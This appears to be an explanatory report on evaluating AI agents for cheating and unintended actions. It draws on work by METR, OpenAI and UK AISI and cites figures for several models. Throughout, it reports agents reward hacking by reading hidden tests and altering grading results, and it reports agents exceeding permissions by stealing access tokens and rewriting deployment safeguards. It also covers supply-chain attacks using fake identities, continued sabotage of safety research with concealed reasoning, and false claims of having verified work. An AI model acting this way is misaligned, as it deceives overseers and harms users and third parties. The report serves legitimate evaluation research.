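METR, in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), compared the SWE-bench grader's results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the software. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

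After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for untidy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. They rejected others because the patches broke something else or did not fix the fault, and in those cases the grader had passed incorrect work.

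METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also checked whether the grader rejected valid patches, and found that it had done so on only one of 27 problems. This conflicts with OpenAI's audit less than it appears to, because OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing.

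The study also gives a good reason to use automatic tests. If experienced maintainers turn down a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted, a score based on their judgement depends heavily on who reviews the patches. A well-built test gives the same result every time and costs little to run, whereas OpenAI needed six engineers for each problem it audited. El Filali and Bedar consider expert marking the best form of human evaluation, but too slow and expensive for continuous use. They say that in practice it is mostly used to calibrate cheaper measures.

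Another advantage of outcome scoring, and the reason Anthropic recommends it, is that it does not penalise legitimate approaches the designers did not foresee. It loses this advantage when the test checks for a particular solution rather than the result, as the one for "get_annotation" did.

### When agents cheat

An agent cheats when it gets a passing score in a way the test's designers meant to exclude, which many papers call reward hacking. In coding benchmarks, a common way to cheat is to find the published solution, either on the web or in the task's own files, which often include the project's change history. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to this kind of cheating. It removed the history from the affected tasks and found no significant cheating in its own runs.

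Agents can also pass without doing the task by exploiting the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that the SWE-bench grader accepts test results produced in the same environment where the agent's patch runs, so a patch can change the results used to grade it. The paper's auditing program, BenchJack, got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks.

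Researchers who count cheating have to decide what evidence they need. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat when the agent carries it out and its commands show the purpose, as when it edits the program that collects the measurements. Attempts count even if the agent reverses them or the environment blocks them. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is not required, because the amount that is visible varies widely between models.

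Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined only runs that passed. To count a run as cheating, they required evidence that there was a way around the task, that the agent deliberately chose to use it, and that this was connected with the grade. An agent that tried to cheat, was blocked and then failed would count under the OWE-Bench rule but not under this one, so the two cheating rates cannot be compared.

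Luo and colleagues used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. In one run they classed as cheating, the agent had been given the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result with the same beginning. They classed other passes separately, as "unearned" but without enough evidence of cheating. In one of these, the agent retrieved only a fragment of an article's introduction, but claimed that the article confirmed its answer and that it had verified everything. Nothing showed that the claim was aimed at the grader. For a user, though, falsely claiming to have checked something is a serious fault whether or not the agent meant to influence the grade.

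On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing attempt involved cheating rose steeply between model generations and then dropped:

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues warn against treating these figures as traits of the models. The runs came from earlier evaluations that differed in whether an agent could access the internet or the history of changes, which affects whether it could look up answers. The denominator also changes, because a task drops out of the count when a model stops cheating on it and fails instead. This effect is small for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rates were 67 per cent for Fable 5 and 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. The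 effect of differences in access is harder to rule out.

Two of the researchers labelled 39 of the runs themselves and agreed on 31. The automatic judges matched their verdicts on all 31, but one researcher was consistently stricter than the other, so the rate depends partly on whose standard the judges follow.

A benchmark's maintainers can try to block each exploit as they find it. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the history that contained the solution, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They therefore run fresh agents after every repair and audit the new passes. In another task, three models had obtained full marks by downloading a published description of a robot they were supposed to reconstruct. With the network blocked, each model made three new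 attempts, and only one of the nine, by Fable 5, succeeded.

The rate also varies with the test. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7 per cent on another. METR suggested that this might be partly because agents could see the scoring program in the first set. Difficulty also seems to matter. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, says that agents cheated in 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. METR rightly presents its own figure as a minimum, because a count of detected cheating leaves out whatever the reviewers missed.

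### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

In June 2026, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made one of the field's best-known measurements unusable. METR (2026) was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

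METR had to decide how to score these runs, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the cheating runs are left out (two of five), and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so these tasks are within the agent's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

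METR usually counts cheating as failure. This fairly records how often the agent did the task as instructed, but it may underestimate what the agent could have done within the rules. Counting cheating as success treats finding a hole in the test as equal to completing the work. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat more on hard tasks. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

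The larger estimates, horizons of 71 and 270 hours, are extrapolations far beyond any task the agent attempted. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of its best competitors. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

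The finding about behaviour is firmer because it holds whichever row of the table one uses. Under METR's conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of a task to pass it. How often it would do so elsewhere is less certain, because METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the task's exact wording affect the rate. METR also writes that it might become more concerned if future models show far fewer such tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

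### What an honest pass leaves out

A single score at the end of a run does not show how far the agent got. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces security tasks with checkpoints that measure this. In one task, the agent had to find a piece of information and use it again several steps later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, and the checkpoints showed that in many failed runs it had never found the information, although the failures had looked like a memory problem. When the agent received a hint about how to tell two network services apart, it found the information in 95.4 per cent of runs, compared with 65.5 per cent when it received an irrelevant message of the same length. The same hint lowered the share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a diagnosis made for one model may not apply to its successor.

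Passes have the same weakness, and it matters more for behaviour. The agent that deleted "exports_old" was able to do the task, reached the goal state and did not cheat, so its pass meets every requirement that Zhu and colleagues set for a score except one item on their checklist, which recommends that a grader also check the parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to change.

On the disk server, this would mean comparing a full list of files before and after the run, which would reveal that the invoices were missing. But the comparison would not detect changes that the agent later reverses, or actions that leave no trace in the files, such as sending a copy of the invoices to an outside address. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of how agents cheat, found that they do legitimate work first and exploit the test in the middle of a run, so neither a scan at the start nor a check of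 the final answer catches the cheating.

The comparison would also list the cache and the old logs, so the grader would still need to know which deletions the administrator would have approved.

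## Defining and counting unintended actions

A tester who calls an action unintended is comparing it with what somebody wanted, and an agent rarely receives a full statement of that. On the disk server, the administrator's prompt gave part of her intention, the target of 80 per cent, and the permissions she granted let the agent delete any file. Her company may also have a policy of keeping accounting records for seven years, and most administrators would expect a newcomer to ask before deleting what might be the only copy of something. Nobody told the agent about the policy or the expectation.

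### Whose intention counts

The same command can be authorised on one server and overreach on another. If the company's policy had been to delete exports after a year, removing "exports_old" would have been routine. Permissions alone do not show whether an action was intended, because people often grant an agent more access than they want it to use.

Sometimes a user wants something that the organisation has forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra continued real coding tasks from the company's own staff. One user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard allowed only the main copy to go live, so the agent rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and tried to use it. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious misbehaviour, even though the user had asked for the result. In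 another task, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice. The agent took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages as that service. The request covered debugging, but nobody had said whether the agent could take the token.

OpenAI says when its coding agents misbehave, it is generally because they are too eager to finish and assume that anything not explicitly prohibited is allowed. An agent that did only what was explicitly allowed would be useless, so testers need a rule for actions that were neither allowed nor prohibited. OpenAI's monitor uses the second-highest of its severity levels for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. METR's catalogue of incidents, described below, includes only steps that were clearly against the user's intention. Both rules require someone to guess what a user would have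 thought, without being able to ask.

Even professional testers can fail to make their intentions clear. In its July 2026 tests, UK AISI meant to authorise nothing beyond the simulated networks, according to OpenAI, but its prompt left open whether agents could use the internet. Inventing identities to deceive a software maintainer was unintended however the prompt is read, but it is less clear that merely looking at an outside website was.

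OpenAI has measured what happens when somebody writes part of the intention down. It placed agents in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. In half of the comparison, the agents also received a confirmation policy, which listed actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases. The rates of unintended outcomes were:

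| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

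The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Perhaps the model had not recognised that purchases needed approval, or perhaps the reminder made it more careful. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a company choosing between two models would see a very different gap between them depending on whether it read the results with or without the policy.

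### Five kinds of unintended action

Unintended actions differ in how they come about, and it helps to sort them into five kinds:

| Kind | What happens | Example on the disk server |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent carries out its plan wrongly | A misplaced quotation mark makes a command delete the wrong folder |
| Side effect | The agent carries out its plan correctly, but with a consequence it did not consider | Deleting old logs stops a program that was still reading them |
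| Overreach | The agent knowingly goes beyond the scope or permissions of its task | It finds "exports_old" protected and gives itself the right to delete it |
| Deception | The agent misleads people about what it did or found | It claims to have checked for a second copy of the invoices |
| Omitted duty | The agent leaves out something it was supposed to do | It finds signs that the disk is failing and does not report them |

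Here, "knowingly" means the transcript shows that the agent had seen information prohibiting the action. An agent that reads a note saying "do not delete" and then deletes the folder has overreached, while one that deletes the folder without opening the note has caused a side effect. The files on the disk look the same in both cases, so a tester who inspects only the server cannot tell which occurred.

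Omissions are easy to miss because there is no action to find, so a tester has to know in advance what the agent should have done. In a simple test, OpenAI gives the agent a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the agent's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Some of these failures may also be deception, if the agent wrote as though it had searched.

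### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR started the list for a risk report covering February to March 2026 and adds new cases as it finds them. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the public cases happened in real use. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

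METR scores each incident on two scales. The overreach scale measures how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using computers it was not meant to use. The deception scale measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a false claim, or choosing methods less likely to be noticed.

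Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, agents subvert routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier they resist people who are investigating them or trying to shut them down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 assigns a finer score, rating overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

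These scales do not measure damage. An agent that used its existing permissions to delete the only copy of a company's invoices would probably score low on overreach, because it had no security to defeat. An agent that broke out of a sandbox and did nothing else would score higher. The scales suit METR's purpose of judging whether agents could escape human control, but a business deciding whether to give an agent access to its files would need a different scale.

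Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. But this conclusion covers only known incidents, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that far more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

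The catalogue also cannot show which models misbehave most, because a company that publishes more about its failures will have more entries. Anthropic's published model assessments supplied 21 of the incidents, 13 of them involving Claude Mythos Preview, while a post by OpenAI supplied three. METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, picking the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Other testers often find cheating too. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found some in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

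Zhong and colleagues counted accidents as well as deliberate actions, so the incident in which a misplaced quotation mark caused a drive to be wiped belongs in their collection of reports but not in METR's. Their collection is more useful for learning what agents break, while METR's is more useful for learning whether agents ignore limits they have understood.

### How tests count unintended actions

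Comparing the environment before and after a run can reveal changes that nobody thought to forbid. A grader could do this with the disk server's files.

A list of forbidden actions takes less work to apply, because a program can search each transcript for them. For the disk task, the list might contain any command that deletes "exports_old". It would miss actions that nobody thought to include, such as making room by moving the invoices to a public web folder. The test would count no unintended actions for an agent that did this.

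Both methods work on ordinary tasks, but those tasks may give an agent little reason to misbehave. Many propensity tests therefore include a tempting shortcut, set a goal that conflicts with a rule, or block every permitted way of reaching the goal.

PropensityBench combines several of these. Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, built it with the University of Maryland and other collaborators. The agent can choose between a safe approach, which keeps failing, and a harmful shortcut that works. Scale reports that safety worsened significantly under this pressure. It also found that many models avoided tools with alarming names without reasoning much about the consequences. This became apparent when the testers gave a dangerous tool a harmless name such as "use_synthetic_data". Scale calls this "shallow alignment", which is reasonable if the agent had other information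 about what the tool did. But if the name was its main source of information, the testers had misled it, and using the tool would be closer to a mistake than to overreach.

### The toxic proactivity benchmark

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents facing a conflict between usefulness and ethics would take harmful or manipulative steps to complete a task or stay in operation. In one kind of scenario, an agent serves its user at others' expense, for example by switching off warnings to hide an error. In the other, it protects itself, for example by tampering with the software that monitors it.

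A language model wrote the scenarios in four stages. It drafted a story about a dilemma and rewrote it until a separate check rated the conflict sharp enough. It then produced supporting evidence, such as logs and emails, and six tools, three acceptable and three harmful. Finally, it checked that all the parts were consistent. One acceptable tool and one harmful tool each ended the run, and the other four were intermediate steps. During a run, a second model generated the result of each action.

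The researchers counted a run as misaligned if the agent ended it by using the harmful tool. They tested ten models on 16 scenarios covering coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, and ran each scenario 25 times per model. The models' misalignment rates ranged from about 22 to 98 per cent, and eight of the ten rates were above 65 per cent.

These rates are high partly by design. The main experiment used settings chosen to bring out as much misbehaviour as possible, with high stakes, an explicit goal and no mention of ethics or responsibility. The researchers then changed one setting at a time:

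| Setting | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.3% |
| Goal implied instead of stated | 44.2% |
| Agent told that it is responsible for the outcome | 57.6% |
| Environment rejects harmful actions completely | 64.1% |
| Agent told to follow rule-based ethics | 65.6% |
| User held responsible for the outcome | 76.9% |
| Low stakes, such as a minor fine | 88.2% |
| Environment gives only minor warnings | 98.7% |
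| Agent told to maximise overall benefit | 98.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that misalignment is widespread and that small changes to a prompt can reduce it. Their evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. The misalignment rate varied between 44 and 99 per cent with the wording of the scenario, so it is not a fixed trait of a model, and there is no particular reason to treat any of these settings as representative of ordinary use. The agents also had only six possible actions, half of them harmful, whereas a real agent could do something else, such as telephone somebody.

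The counting rule, by contrast, lowers the measured rate. If an agent used a harmful intermediate tool but never the final one, the researchers recorded a "failed attempt", which does not count towards the rate. On a real system, switching off the warnings would have been an unintended action whatever happened afterwards. The choice of models is also a problem, because Gemini 3 Flash generated the scenarios and simulated the environment but was also one of the ten models tested. It had the highest rate, and the researchers did not test whether its part in building the scenarios affected its score.

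### OpenAI's tests of obedience to restrictions

In OpenAI's tests, the barrier is part of the task. One test uses Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may run them outside its sandbox. Each run starts after Auto-review has rejected a command and told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative. It fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's configuration. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5 per cent of runs, almost always by retrying. It exploited a gap in 0.3 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never failed.

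In a similar test, the barrier is a warning from the environment, such as a message that access is denied. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around it in 19 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64 per cent, though GPT-5.6 Sol pressed on after 5 per cent of refusals in the auto-review test. Auto-review explained what the agent must not do next, whereas an error message may not make clear whether an action is forbidden or something is merely set up wrongly. OpenAI counted any attempt that broke the spirit of the restriction, and says most of the situations had low stakes.

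OpenAI's third test followed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while the company's agents were working on ExploitGym. OpenAI took some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and hid a second copy of the flag in the surrounding software as a decoy, or honeypot. Getting this copy took about as much effort as one of ExploitGym's easier tasks, but the agent was not authorised to attack that software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs.

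OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. It says it did not create honeypot exercises to prepare the model for the third, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This makes it less likely that the model had just learned the tests. But OpenAI designed, ran and reported all three tests itself, and it warns that the count of zero in the honeypot test covers only two planted services in one kind of task.

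### UK AISI's sabotage tests

AI companies use agents in their own safety research, so a model that sabotaged this work could make later models less safe. For example, it could weaken a safeguard or put a subtle bug into a monitoring program. In November 2025, UK AISI published its first tests for such sabotage, on three of Anthropic's Claude models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) reports a larger set of tests on four newer ones.

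The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which the model under test works as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the research threatens the model's continued operation. The agent completes each task without human intervention. Language models then search the transcripts for sabotage, and people review the findings.

UK AISI found no case in which a model began sabotage on its own. Automatic graders flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed these flags to grader error. The tests also looked for failures to act, specifically refusals to help with safety research. Earlier models often refused, but Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did.

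The institute then tested whether the models would continue sabotage that was already under way. A separate model wrote realistic records of an agent sabotaging a project, including the agent's reasoning, and the testers cut these records off at various points. The model under test received a record as its own earlier work and had to pick up from there. It could reveal and correct the problem or carry on with the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

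Mythos Preview was also more likely to conceal what it was doing. When the record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why. Mythos Preview rarely continued the sabotage, so the 65 per cent applies to a small fraction of its runs.

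The first kind of test resembles actual use more closely than the second. Its result is reassuring for those 297 situations, although a model that sabotaged only when it was confident of escaping notice would have passed. The second kind puts a model in a situation it might never encounter. UK AISI defends this test by arguing that one agent may inherit another's work in a company that uses several models. It also suggests that models that continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says this relationship remains unclear.

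### The simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI based another test on recent incidents in which agents had attacked real open-source projects. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that others trust and rely on. In the test, an agent attempts a difficult cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the whole environment by writing the result of every tool call.

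Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results the institute published on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The testers had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks in the released product.

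It was partly unclear what the agents were allowed to do in these runs, and UK AISI measured how much that mattered. OpenAI reports that in the institute's pre-release tests, GPT-6 Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on a gap in the instructions. The two remaining runs are harder to excuse, and so is the use of fake identities. The published accounts do not explain why the later rate of 29.2 per cent is so much higher than 12 per cent. The institute may have changed the scenarios or counted different actions.

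GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It would rank as the most careful of the three models if testers counted requests for permission, but as the least careful if they counted attacks.

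UK AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model often suspected the environment was a simulation. If the model attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published its account. The institute notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their scope.

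OpenAI's honeypot test and UK AISI's simulation both measure attacks on targets outside the assigned task, but they rank the same two models in opposite order. In the honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 55.4 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. The honeypot was internal software near the target, whereas the simulation included an imitation internet and developers who could be deceived. Until somebody shows which of these differences affects the results, neither test supports a general claim that one model is more likely than the other to leave its assigned scope.

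### What to divide by

A count of unintended actions becomes a rate only when the tester divides it by something, and testers have not agreed on what. Suppose that the disk agent deletes "exports_old" three times in 200 runs. In those runs it executes 6,000 commands over 50 hours, and it finds the folder in 40 of them. The tester could report any of these rates:

- 1.5 per cent of runs
- 0.05 per cent of commands
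- 7.5 per cent of the runs in which it had the opportunity
- one deletion in about 17 hours.

The rate per opportunity comes closest to measuring propensity, because it leaves out runs in which the agent never faced the choice. The rate per run also depends on capability. A more capable agent might find the folder in 80 runs and delete it in six, which doubles the rate per run to 3 per cent even though its propensity to delete is the same. A company that wants to predict its losses needs the rate per run or per hour, but the test's figure applies only if the agent would have the same opportunities on the company's servers as in the test.

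Opportunities for unintended actions are often difficult to count because the tester must decide what qualifies as one. Counting is easier when the test plants them. In an OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could come across a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found the board in at least 97.5 per cent of runs, so nearly every run contained an opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 27 per cent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

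Reports do not always state which tasks a rate covers. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0 per cent without the confirmation policy, but its overall rate of unintended outcomes was 18.8 per cent. The first rate must cover a smaller group of tasks, presumably those in which a transaction could occur.

Stating the denominator matters even more when rates are low. In the simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, each model wrote the next turn in 54,218 tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135 per cent. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, 100,000 such turns would produce about 63 serious flags. The simulation did not measure the rate per session, which would be higher because a long session contains many turns. Milder flags occurred in 13.62 per cent of tasks for GPT-6 Astra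 and 19.46 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tester who counted them too would report a rate more than 100 times higher.

### How much weight these tests can bear

In its risk report, METR judged whether agents inside AI companies could start operating without permission. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and relied more on incidents, on what companies' training rewards, and on the absence of certain events. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

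According to an earlier progress report by METR, the main difficulty with measuring propensity is that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and choose to behave better. This would make agents look safer than they are. Very realistic simulations might solve the problem, but METR is unsure whether anyone can build them. Contrived scenarios can make agents look less safe than they are, because they put agents under pressures they would seldom meet at work. A benchmark can have both problems at once, and there is no known way to tell which has affected the score more.

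Some organisations that run propensity tests are cautious for similar reasons. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had three days to test Astra, which often wrote that it was being evaluated. According to OpenAI, Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, found nothing of concern in one test of whether the model contradicts what it has learned, but calls the research "too nascent for meaningful interpretation".

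The makers of these benchmarks reply that real incidents come too late and under conditions that vary too much. Scale argues that simulated pressure reveals agents' "true inclinations", and Wang and colleagues point out that simulation lets researchers observe extreme behaviour without the cost and danger of a live test. Scale's claim is too strong, given how much framing changed the results in the toxic proactivity benchmark. UK AISI's experiment with the explicit scope offers a better argument for simulation. The institute changed only the instructions, so it could show that clearer wording prevented most of the attacks. METR's catalogue cannot show this, because nobody can rerun an incident with a different prompt.

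METR is exploring propensity tests of its own. Propensity benchmarks are useful for showing what makes misbehaviour more or less likely within a test, and that a model can behave in a certain way. They are much weaker as estimates of how often it will do so in actual use.

More realistic scenarios would still depend on testers anticipating what agents might do wrong. UK AISI wrote its supply-chain test after agents had attacked real projects, and OpenAI wrote its honeypot test after the Hugging Face break-in. UK AISI believes it can greatly expand tests based on past incidents, but in results quoted by Help Net Security, it said that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still "an urgent and open technical question".

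## Reading the record of a run

Most counts of unintended actions start with somebody reading transcripts. A test can produce thousands, so testers often have a judge model read them first and flag the runs that need attention. The count then depends on what the transcripts recorded and how often the judge is wrong.

### What a transcript contains and omits

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, the tools, the scaffold's settings and any standing instructions. Execution is the loop of model output, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the agent's final submission, the grader's verdict and the rubric the grader applied. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may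 each add instructions. If the disk agent's scaffold had included an instruction never to ask questions, a reviewer who did not see it would wrongly blame the model for not asking about "exports_old".

Even a complete transcript records only what passes through the scaffold, so it may not show some effects of a command. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, therefore gives its judge model both the transcript and a list of changes to the database. Human reviewers who check the judge look through this list for unexpected changes and trace each one to the step that caused it.

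The model's full reasoning may also be missing from the record. Some developers release only a summary, which can leave out the one sentence showing that the agent understood a prohibition.

When several agents work together, one agent's transcript may not explain its behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that bypass an intended workflow by doing each other favours. Reviewers in the study read both agents' transcripts to decide whether one had asked for the favour or the other had offered it. For the same reason, METR's investigators needed the message board as well as the transcripts to understand the Hugging Face break-in.

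### From automated scan to human label

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a review procedure based on practice at UK AISI, METR and other organisations. It illustrates the procedure with a model that had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. The researchers first read some transcripts themselves and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. To find out how common this was, they built a scanner (any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts). The first version searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" and missed refusals that used other words.

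The researchers switched to a judge model that sorted each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting the task). The judge had to read whole transcripts because some agents refused at first and complied later. In early trials, it sometimes started solving the hacking exercise instead of grading the run, until the researchers clarified its instructions.

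Judges also sometimes flag something that is not in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise making the judge cite the passage behind each flag, so that a person can read it in context and confirm or reject the flag. The person's decision becomes the run's label.

Before relying on a scanner, testers compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs. The sample has to include runs the scanner did not flag, so that testers can see what it misses. Ideally, the human reviewers do not know the scanner's verdicts. In a check on 400 samples, the refusal scanner chose the right category 99.0 per cent of the time. That is a high score, but refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and a researcher on the project had assigned the labels. The team also changed its definition of indirect refusal after seeing the results, and checked the new version against the same kind of labels. Kirgis and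 colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric.

How accurate a scanner needs to be depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to find out whether a coding agent has ever deleted a database, the scanner must not miss a real case, but false alarms are tolerable because a person can quickly discard them. Estimating how often the agent deletes databases requires knowing both how often the scanner raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases.

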